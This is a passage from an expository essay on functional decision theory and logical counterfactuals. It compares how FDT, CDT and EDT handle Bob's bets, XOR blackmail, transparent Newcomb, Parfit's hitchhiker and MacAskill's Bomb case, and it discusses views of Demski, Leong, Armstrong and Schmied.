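- The claim is literally true. Subtracting 1048 and then 6288 from both sides shows that 0 is not 0, and no number equals itself.
- Addition works normally except for this one pair of numbers. Then 1 + 6288 + 1047 is still 7336, so the order and grouping of a sum can matter.
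- The plus sign stands for a different operation, such as subtraction.
- The numeral "1048" names some other number, so place value no longer works as usual.
- Numerals to the left of the equals sign are in base 10 and those to the right are in base 16.

The function in Bob's bets allows a similar range of readings. Suppose the agent reinterprets one instruction so that its program yields Bet 1, and reads the instruction the same way inside P. PA then proves that the program outputs Bet 1, and P is false. If the agent uses the new reading for its own output but keeps the old one inside P, P stays true. Kocurek says that context determines which interpretations are reasonable, but gives no rule that would determine whether P is true here. One could argue for the first reading by requiring a word to keep one meaning throughout a calculation. That requirement seems sensible, but it is an addition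 to Kocurek's account.

### Subjective counterfactuals

Abram Demski thinks people have looked too hard for the correct consequences of an impossible supposition. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, he compares the search with the early history of probability. The people who worked out the laws of probability let each person choose their own probabilities, as long as these fit together. For example, the probabilities of rain and of no rain must add up to 1. They could work out these laws without first discovering the right probability for every event. Demski credits Sam Eisenstat with the corresponding view of counterfactuals, that an agent may believe a wide range of things about what would happen if it acted differently, subject to a few constraints.

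One constraint is that what the agent predicts for the act it actually performs must match what happens. If it believes that it would lose 10 by taking Bet 2, it can test this by taking Bet 2. Demski calls a theory with little more than this constraint "Permissive CDT", because it counts almost any counterfactual reasoning as rational. For example, it allows an agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

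On the permissive theory, the agent may believe either thing about P. Suppose it believes that P is false and would remain false whichever bet it took. It takes Bet 1 and loses 1, as expected, and nothing contradicts its belief that Bet 2 would have lost 10. Experimenting doesn't settle the matter. If it takes Bet 2 in a later round and wins 1, it can conclude that P happened to be true that time and that Bet 1 would have won 10. Demski notes that problems like Newcomb's generally have this feature, because an act's payoff depends on whether the agent takes it.

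He rejects the permissive theory for a different reason. He argues that if an agent's counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones, someone can offer it a series of bets that it finds acceptable but that together guarantee a loss. He concludes that what the agent expects if it *were* to take an act should equal what it expects *given* that it takes the act, as in EDT. Under this constraint, P is false when the agent imagines taking Bet 1. The agent expects −1 from Bet 1 and 1 from Bet 2, so it takes Bet 2.

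The two expectations have to agree in the actual world, but Demski doesn't want the agent to calculate one from the other. If they also agreed in every hypothetical case, the agent would again refuse to cross the bridge in Troll Bridge.

Demski's view gives the clearest verdict on P of any considered so far, but a defender of FDT may not want to accept it. The critic of Bet 2 complained that FDT can reach Bet 2 only by reasoning as EDT does, and a defender who accepts Demski's constraint more or less concedes this. The constraint also doesn't apply to an act to which the agent assigns zero probability, because no expectation is defined given that act. An agent already certain that it will take Bet 2 can therefore believe anything about Bet 1 without violating the constraint.

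### Raw counterfactuals

Chris Leong (2019), in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, tries to replace the impossible supposition with a possible one. When a CDT agent imagines acting differently, it changes the act by "surgery" and leaves the past alone. If someone defects in the prisoner's dilemma, the imagined alternative is that a person disposed to defect suddenly cooperates. Leong regards this inconsistent scenario as a shortcut for a consistent one, the *raw counterfactual*, in which the person was disposed to cooperate all along and everything that depends on her disposition is different too. The shortcut is harmless in everyday cases but fails in Newcomb's problem, because the forecast depends on the agent's disposition.

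FDT removes most of the inconsistency by changing the forecast along with the act, but it still supposes that a function f outputs b when it actually outputs a. Leong instead proposes finding another function f′ that outputs b and otherwise resembles f, and replacing f with f′ everywhere that f matters. The agent and the twin in the imagined scenario both run f′, and the predictor has modelled f′, so nothing in the scenario is impossible.

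Yudkowsky and Soares thought that their own variant of FDT, in which the agent imagines using another decision function, still required counterpossibles. Leong's version seems to escape this objection. The imagined predictor studies f′ and predicts it correctly, so we don't have to imagine f behaving like f′. Because the substitution covers both players, this version also handles the twin prisoner's dilemma, which was awkward for Kocurek's contingent reading.

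An agent that knows too much about itself may find that only one scenario is consistent with its knowledge. Leong suggests that it set aside some of that knowledge while it compares its options. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that knows it maximises money can consistently imagine only taking the $10. If it forgets everything about itself except that it takes the $5 with some probability p, it can compare the possible values of p. It expects 5p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 5p dollars, which is highest when p is 0, so it takes the $10. Leong thinks the chicken rule works for the same reason, since it lets a proof-based agent act as though it had forgotten its own output.

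To evaluate Bet 1, the agent would replace both itself and the program mentioned in P with a program that outputs Bet 1. PA does not prove that the new program outputs Bet 2, so P is false and Bet 1 pays −1. If the agent instead substitutes a program that outputs Bet 2, P is true and Bet 2 pays 1. This works even if P contains the agent's full source code, because the substitution also changes the text on Bob's slip.

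But it works only if P is one of the places where f matters. Leong's method takes the list of linked processes as an input, and Leong doesn't specify how f′ must resemble f. A critic who thinks that P doesn't depend on the agent's choice will replace the program and leave Bob's slip unchanged. That scenario is also possible, since a program that takes Bet 1 can face a slip about a different program that takes Bet 2, and it would then win 10. Raw counterfactuals therefore let FDT avoid impossible suppositions, but they don't settle which bet to take. The defender can still object that P in the critic's scenario is no longer about the program that is betting, while Bob's bet is supposed to be about the agent that takes it.

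### Is functional decision theory a theory at all?

In 2026 the philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog drew a much harsher conclusion from these difficulties, arguing in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* that FDT is too incomplete to recommend anything. Every FDT recommendation depends on how other mathematical functions would behave in a world where one function broke the laws of mathematics, and on this view there is no fact about that. In Newcomb's problem, for example, the predictor's model of the agent is rarely an exact copy. If the agent's algorithm impossibly output two-boxing, nothing would determine what the predictor's slightly different algorithm would output.

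The obvious fix is to ask what one would expect on learning that one's algorithm gives a certain output. Bentham's Bulldog replies that this turns FDT into a kind of EDT. Suppose a gene makes people likely to take both boxes, and the predictor looks only at the gene. Learning that one's algorithm takes one box would be evidence that one lacks the gene, so the revised theory recommends taking one box, whereas FDT is supposed to recommend taking both.

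A further repair is to count only what the agent would learn about other algorithms. But the smoking lesion problem can be changed to include an algorithm that checks whether a person has the lesion and, if so, damages her health and makes her more likely to smoke. Under the repaired theory, she should then not smoke. FDT needs a measure of how closely two algorithms are linked that doesn't depend on how well their outputs correlate or on irrelevant resemblances, such as two people making similar jokes. Bentham's Bulldog sees no prospect of one, and calls FDT a collection of suggestions.

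A last difficulty arises when two algorithms count as the same only if their outputs match. For example, an agent might play a prisoner's dilemma against someone who defects and whose psychology matched hers at every moment before the game. If she defects too, they are running the same algorithm, and FDT implies that she should have cooperated. If she cooperates, their algorithms differ, and FDT implies that she should have defected.

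Defenders of FDT sometimes answer that CDT also relies on impossible suppositions, because it imagines the agent's act changing while her decision function stays the same. Schwarz disagrees, saying that when a causal decision theorist considers taking one box, she imagines a situation where her decision function outputs one-boxing, which is possible. This seems right about most versions of CDT, including those of Lewis and Joyce. It is less clear for an agent that is certain of its own code, because there is no possible world in which that code outputs anything else.

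In *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, Stuart Armstrong agrees that FDT as stated relies on counterpossibles and on an undefined idea of when two algorithms are the same, but he thinks these are faults in how the theory is stated. His pragmatic FDT agent acts only on matches it can test. It would not count the gene as a match, because no test would show the gene changing with the agent's decision. Armstrong also sketches an answer to explosion. A false assumption leads to nonsense only if one reasons from it for long enough, so his agent follows fixed rules that stop its reasoning before that point. He thinks CDT does the same when it cuts the link between an act and its causes. His method fails against a predictor who rewards the agent for choosing its second-best option.

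Two different algorithms might also be linked without statistics on how often they have agreed. Suppose the agent's twin runs the same program in a language that swaps capital and small letters. If the agent assumes that its program cooperates, it can translate the run line by line into the twin's language and conclude that the twin cooperates. The same translation shows that the twin defects if the agent assumes that its own program does. The method needs a limit like Armstrong's, because one of the two assumptions is false, and an agent that combined the false assumption with a full calculation of its own output could derive anything.

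When the agent applies this reasoning to Bob's bets, it assumes that its program outputs Bet 1. PA then proves that output, so as long as PA is consistent, P is false and Bet 1 pays −1. A critic can object that the agent concludes P is false only because it chose when to stop reasoning, since it could also have reasoned from the program's actual code to the conclusion that P is true. A defender then needs a reason to leave the actual output out of the calculation, other than that including it causes trouble. The best reason is probably that the agent is still deciding, and a calculation that starts from its decision can't help it decide.

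## Does what the agent has already observed stay fixed when it imagines another output?

In Bob's bets as described so far, the agent chooses without seeing whether P is true. An agent who has seen part of the outcome must decide whether to hold that observation fixed when she imagines another output. CDT and EDT agents hold it fixed, while an FDT agent lets it change if it depends on her output. She may therefore evaluate an option by imagining that she never saw what she has seen.

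### XOR blackmail

Decision theorists call the termite letter case "XOR blackmail", because "xor" is the logical term for "exactly one of the two". The letter comes only if the house has no termites and the homeowner will pay the $1,000, or if it has termites and she will not pay. Termites would cost her $1,000,000. Assume the predictor's forecasts are always right.

Suppose the letter has arrived. If the homeowner pays, there are no termites and she loses 1,000. If she refuses, there are termites and she loses 1,000,000. With the letter held fixed, paying looks better by 999,000, which is why an EDT agent pays.

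An FDT agent compares the two outputs as they looked before the letter came. Let t be the probability of termites.

| Output on receiving the letter | Termites (probability t) | No termites (probability 1 − t) |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | No letter, −1,000,000 | Letter, −1,000 |
| Refuse | Letter, −1,000,000 | No letter, 0 |

An agent who would pay loses 1,000,000t + 1,000(1 − t) on average, and one who would refuse loses 1,000,000t. Refusing therefore saves 1,000(1 − t), or 900 if t is 0.1. Refusing also subjunctively dominates paying, because whether there are termites does not depend on the agent's output, and refusing is at least as good with or without them. This argument could not use "letter" and "no letter" as its states, because the output helps determine which one holds.

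A CDT agent also refuses, but she holds fixed both the letter and whether she has termites, so for her paying costs an extra 1,000 in either case. *Cheating Death in Damascus* gives the same difference for FDT because it counts the payment even when the agent has termites. Under the letter's terms, a paying agent with termites would not receive the letter, so she would have nothing to pay. FDT still recommends refusing if the payment is left out in that case.

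Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference by asking what would have happened if an agent who had termites and refused to pay had paid instead. Fiona, who follows FDT, answers that the letter would not have come. Carl, who follows CDT, answers that it would have come anyway and he would have lost another $1,000. His answer implies that a predictor who never errs would have made a mistake.

EDT can go wrong even when the forecasts are imperfect. If there is a 50% chance of termites and the predictor is right only 51% of the time, an EDT agent who has received the letter expects to lose 0.49 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 491,000 by paying and 0.51 × 1,000,000 = 510,000 by refusing, so she still pays.

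### Making bad outcomes inconsistent

In *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, MIRI's 2017 exchange about Death in Damascus, the reader who questioned Soares accepted that never paying is the best strategy at the start, but thought that someone who has received the letter should pay. With a perfect predictor, paying after receiving the letter is consistent only with a house without termites, so the homeowner seems able to change whether she has termites by paying.

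Soares replied that paying has no effect on the termites and only loses the homeowner $1,000. There are four possible worlds, with or without the letter and with or without termites, and the predictor's accuracy rules out two of them. If she would refuse to pay, the consistent worlds are "letter and termites" and "no letter and no termites". If she would pay, they are "letter and no termites" and "no letter and termites". Her choice determines which pair is consistent, but not whether the house has termites. Paying would cost her $1,000 and ensure only that the letter comes when the house has no termites, instead of when it does.

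He thinks every decision works this way, because a full enough description of the world contradicts every option that a deterministic agent doesn't take. A programmer writes a program that compares options in order to make it contradictory for the program to output a worse one. Similarly, tax software works because the only consistent way for electricity to flow through the computer is the one that completes the tax return.

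To make a forecast, the predictor has to imagine the homeowner holding the letter in a house without termites. If she would refuse to pay, that scenario contradicts itself, and an honest predictor can't send the letter to a house without termites. Soares suggests that the homeowner should act as if she doesn't yet know whether her own situation is contradictory in this way. Nobody meets a contradiction in the real world, and Soares writes that "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked". Levinstein compares this with a standard method in game theory, which works out what players would do at a late stage of a game even if rational players would never reach that stage.

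Soares uses the cosmic ray problem to show that the agent's decision theory can determine whether a description is consistent. In his version, the agent knows that she takes the $100 rather than the $1 if and only if a ray has hit her. An EDT agent takes the $1 to avoid the hospital bill, so the description is true of her. She loses money through a self-fulfilling belief, much like the proof-based agent that took $5 instead of $10. A CDT or FDT agent takes the $100 without any ray having hit her, so the description is false of her. Soares considers it an advantage for a decision theory to make descriptions of bad outcomes inconsistent.

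This is convincing in the cosmic ray case, since the agent contradicts only a claim about what she will do. It is harder to accept when she contradicts a claim about something she can see.

### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

In a version of Newcomb's problem that Gary Drescher published in 2006, both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she forecasts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. If the agent sees two full boxes and that observation is held fixed, two-boxing pays $1,001,000 and one-boxing pays $1,000,000, so CDT and EDT agents take both. An EDT agent can already see what is in box B, so one-boxing would give her no further evidence that it is full.

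Fiona handles the observation differently. Her decision function takes what she sees as an input, and it has one output for "full" and another for "empty". Seeing a full box tells her which of these outputs she is now choosing. She then calculates the consequences of that output *without* assuming that the box is full. If the forecast is right 99% of the time, and q is the probability that she takes both boxes when box B is empty, her outputs for "full" are worth:

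- "One box": 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 1,000q = 990,000 + 10q.
- "Both boxes": 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000q = 10,010 + 990q.

Yudkowsky and Soares print the 10,010 as "$110,00", evidently a typo. If box B is empty, she has no reason to leave the $1,000, so q should be 1. The values are then $990,010 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. She takes one box, although she can see that taking the other as well would add $1,000.

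Yudkowsky and Soares admit that this looks strange, but they compare it with a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds an agent dying in the desert and will take her to the city only if she will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can't enforce payment but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once in the city, the agent gains nothing by paying, so CDT and EDT agents would not pay, and the driver leaves them to die. This problem has the same structure as the transparent boxes, with the rescue in place of the million. Many people nevertheless think the agent should pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that people judge the two cases differently because of the framing, or because it feels wrong to betray someone who has saved your life.

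They also argue that a rational agent shouldn't expect information to harm her. An EDT agent expects $990,000 in the ordinary problem, where she takes one box, but only $11,000 in the transparent one. She would pay up to $979,000 to have box B covered before the predictor forecasts her choice.

Schwarz still calls FDT's advice in such cases insane. He imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and who will never be in a similar situation again. FDT tells them to refuse, because people who refuse rarely receive threats. But this person has already received a threat and can no longer choose to avoid it. Schwarz adds that FDT may judge an act entirely by scenarios in which nobody performs it, since someone who never receives a threat cannot refuse one.

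FDT's advice in Schwarz's example depends on how often the blackmailer makes mistakes. In a similar case from Yudkowsky and Soares, the blackmailer demands $1,000 and threatens to do something that would cost the agent $1,000,000. If the blackmailer wrongly threatens a fraction e of those who would refuse, refusing loses $1,000,000e on average, while paying loses $1,000. Fiona, the FDT agent, therefore refuses if e is below 0.1% and pays if it is higher. (Yudkowsky and Soares write that she pays at 0.011%, presumably meaning 0.11%.) If the ruin in Schwarz's example also costs $1,000,000, FDT recommends refusing to pay the $1 only if the blackmailer wrongly threatens fewer than one refuser in a million.

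Schwarz also disputes the claim that FDT agents do better. If two agents see the same boxes, the one who takes both leaves with $1,000 more, whether box B is full or empty. FDT agents do better only if we also count how often they find box B full. Schwarz thinks it makes sense to count this when designing an agent, but he doesn't think it shows the agent's act is rational. He concedes that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

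In another of his examples, the agent has observed his own existence. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, and has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. FDT therefore recommends having children, and he ends up worse off than a CDT agent in his position. A defender can say that the comparison leaves out the sons who would never have been born, but it is hard to see why this man should care about that now.

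### If Bob announces the answer

Bob's bets can have a transparent version too. Suppose Bob tells the agent whether P is true before it bets. P now means that PA proves that the agent takes Bet 2 after hearing what Bob in fact says. The agent is still a program that stops, and Bob tells the truth. A *policy* specifies what to do after each possible observation, and Yudkowsky and Soares say in a footnote that they prefer a version of FDT that chooses policies rather than single acts. The agent has four:

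| If Bob says P is true | If Bob says P is false | What Bob can truthfully say | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 2 | Bet 2 | P is true | 1 |
| Bet 2 | Bet 1 | Either | 1 or −1 |
| Bet 1 | Bet 1 | P is false | −1 |
| Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Neither | None |

A CDT agent takes Bet 1 whatever Bob says, because that bet pays 9 more with P held fixed. Bob therefore has to say that P is false, and the agent loses 1. An EDT agent that trusts Bob completely follows the second policy. If Bob says that P is true, the agent is certain that it will take Bet 2, so its expected value for Bet 1 is undefined and it takes Bet 2. If Bob says that P is false, the agent is certain that it will take Bet 1 and does so, which means Bob decides whether it wins or loses.

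An agent that always takes Bet 2 is guaranteed to win 1. It would take Bet 2 even after hearing that P is false, when the bet would seem certain to lose 10. A truthful Bob can never tell it that P is false, and if Bob lied, the agent would still win 1, because PA would still prove that it takes Bet 2. These results require no impossible suppositions, since each row describes a different program. But a critic can still object that, after hearing that P is true, the agent gives up 9 by not taking Bet 1.

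### Bomb

The predictor in the transparent Newcomb problem can be wrong, and some of her mistakes leave an FDT agent worse off. In Bomb, a case from MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, a mistake can lead to the agent's death. The agent must take one of two open boxes. Left holds a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put a bomb in Left if and only if the simulation took Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and she left a note saying that she predicted Right and that the bomb is in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe and will never face another predictor, so her choice can't affect how anyone treats her later.

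Let D be the loss from burning to death, in dollars.

| | Predictor forecast Right (bomb in Left) | Predictor forecast Left (no bomb) |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | −D | 0 |
| Take Right | −100 | −100 |

The agent can see the bomb. If it holds that observation fixed, it loses D by taking Left and 100 by taking Right, so Right is better by D − 100. CDT and EDT agents take Right.

When FDT compares the two outputs from before the forecast, Right costs $100 for certain, while Left costs D only if the predictor errs, or D × 10⁻²⁴ on average. Left is therefore better unless D is more than $10²⁶. If the agent values her life at $10 million, her expected loss from the bomb is far less than a billionth of a cent. FDT therefore tells her to take Left to save $100, even though she burns to death as a result.

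MacAskill thinks this is worse than anything CDT or EDT recommends. It violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which says that an agent who is certain of the state and of each option's outcome should take the option with the best outcome. He thinks any plausible decision theory should satisfy this principle, because it applies only when the agent has no uncertainty.

Abram Demski replied in comments on MacAskill's essay that we should judge the choice by the probabilities that define the problem. He argues that a problem should include a reliable way of putting agents into it, and that we should ask how well agents do under that procedure. In Bomb, an agent who would take Left almost never faces a bomb. Demski compares the agent who burns to a gambler who loses a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour and then complains that the bet was irrational. He adds that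 this reply needs no impossible suppositions, because one can write Bomb as an ordinary one-player game with a chance move, in which Left is part of the best overall strategy.

MacAskill objects that this standard ignores evidence. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but after tasting both you prefer hummus. He says that judging by your original probabilities would favour avocado. Demski answers that those probabilities favour the policy of eating whichever sandwich you turn out to prefer, which now means choosing hummus. That seems right, because an agent can use her original probabilities to choose how to respond to evidence.

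The comparison with the gambler is less convincing. The gambler learns that he has lost after placing his bet, whereas the agent facing the bomb can still take Right. Demski has shown that it is best to be someone who would take Left, but MacAskill can accept this and still ask why the agent should take Left *now*.

Some of the case's force may also come from MacAskill's description, which, as one commenter points out, doesn't say what the simulation saw. If it saw no bomb, the forecast depends only on what the agent does when she sees no bomb. She can then take Left when she sees no bomb and Right when she sees one, as an updateless agent would. If the simulation saw a bomb, the agent can't tell whether she is the simulation. A selfish agent might reason that her choice doesn't matter if she is simulated and that Left will kill her if she is real, so she should take Right. Updateless decision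 theory can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it values whole histories of the world rather than what happens to "me". Another commenter replies that even a selfish person would want to commit to Left before opening her eyes.

A predictor this accurate is also hard to believe in. A person who saw the bomb would have much more reason to think someone had misinformed her. If her life is worth $10 million to her, and she initially thought there was more than a 1 in 100,000 chance that Left would contain a bomb *whatever* she would do, FDT recommends Right. This may explain why people find Left absurd, but it doesn't answer MacAskill, who stipulates the error rate.

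### Keeping commitments

MacAskill suggests evaluating acts and dispositions separately, each by its own consequences. Paying a blackmailer can then be the right act even if refusing is the right disposition to have. In 2026, Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* developed a similar idea. (LessWrong is a forum that has hosted much of the discussion of FDT.) Everyone agrees that someone who could commit in advance to not paying a blackmailer should make that commitment. Schmied proposes making one general commitment now, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to earlier.

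Someone who keeps this commitment pays the driver, takes only one transparent box and takes Left in Bomb. Schmied also rewrites Bomb so that the predictor explicitly forecasts what the agent would do on seeing the bomb, which removes the doubt about the simulation. On this reading, FDT's defenders no longer have to say that burning to death is the rational choice, or that the agent can change the past. The agent keeps her earlier commitment, even though doing so is irrational by the time she sees the bomb.

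The commitment reading makes the choice easier to understand, but accepting it concedes much of what FDT's critics wanted. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that FDT identifies the rational act and present it as a rival to CDT. A causal decision theorist can agree that people should bind themselves in advance and still say that the act itself is a mistake. Schmied doesn't think the commitment reading is the whole truth either. *Decision theory and metaphysics*, the series that opens with this proposal, later defends the metaphysical claims that the proposal avoids.

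Philosophers also debate whether a rational agent can act on an earlier plan against her present preferences. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys arguments that she can. Some philosophers argue that it can be rational not to reconsider a plan. Others evaluate ways of deliberating first, and argue that it is rational to follow a beneficial one even when it leads to an act the agent would rather not perform.

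Soares says in the MIRI exchange that he has committed to following FDT in all problems that begin in his future, and that CDT agents should agree to do the same. But a CDT agent has no reason to extend the commitment to forecasts already based on its earlier self. Soares describes a researcher who has a copy of a wealthy agent's original source code and can release a virus that would cost each of them $150 million. Only a payment of $100 million from the agent would stop the virus, and the researcher releases it only if confident that the agent will pay. A CDT agent pays even if it had a chance to rewrite itself after the researcher copied the code, because the rewrite could not change the copy. An FDT agent refuses to pay. Schmied thinks this difference hardly matters for people, since almost nobody has studied another person's past self closely enough to forecast such a choice.

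The commitment reading doesn't settle Bob's original bets, where the agent has seen nothing that it could commit to disregarding. Schmied treats what would follow from a different choice as a separate question. An agent deciding whether to commit to Bet 2 would still have to work out whether P would be true if it did.
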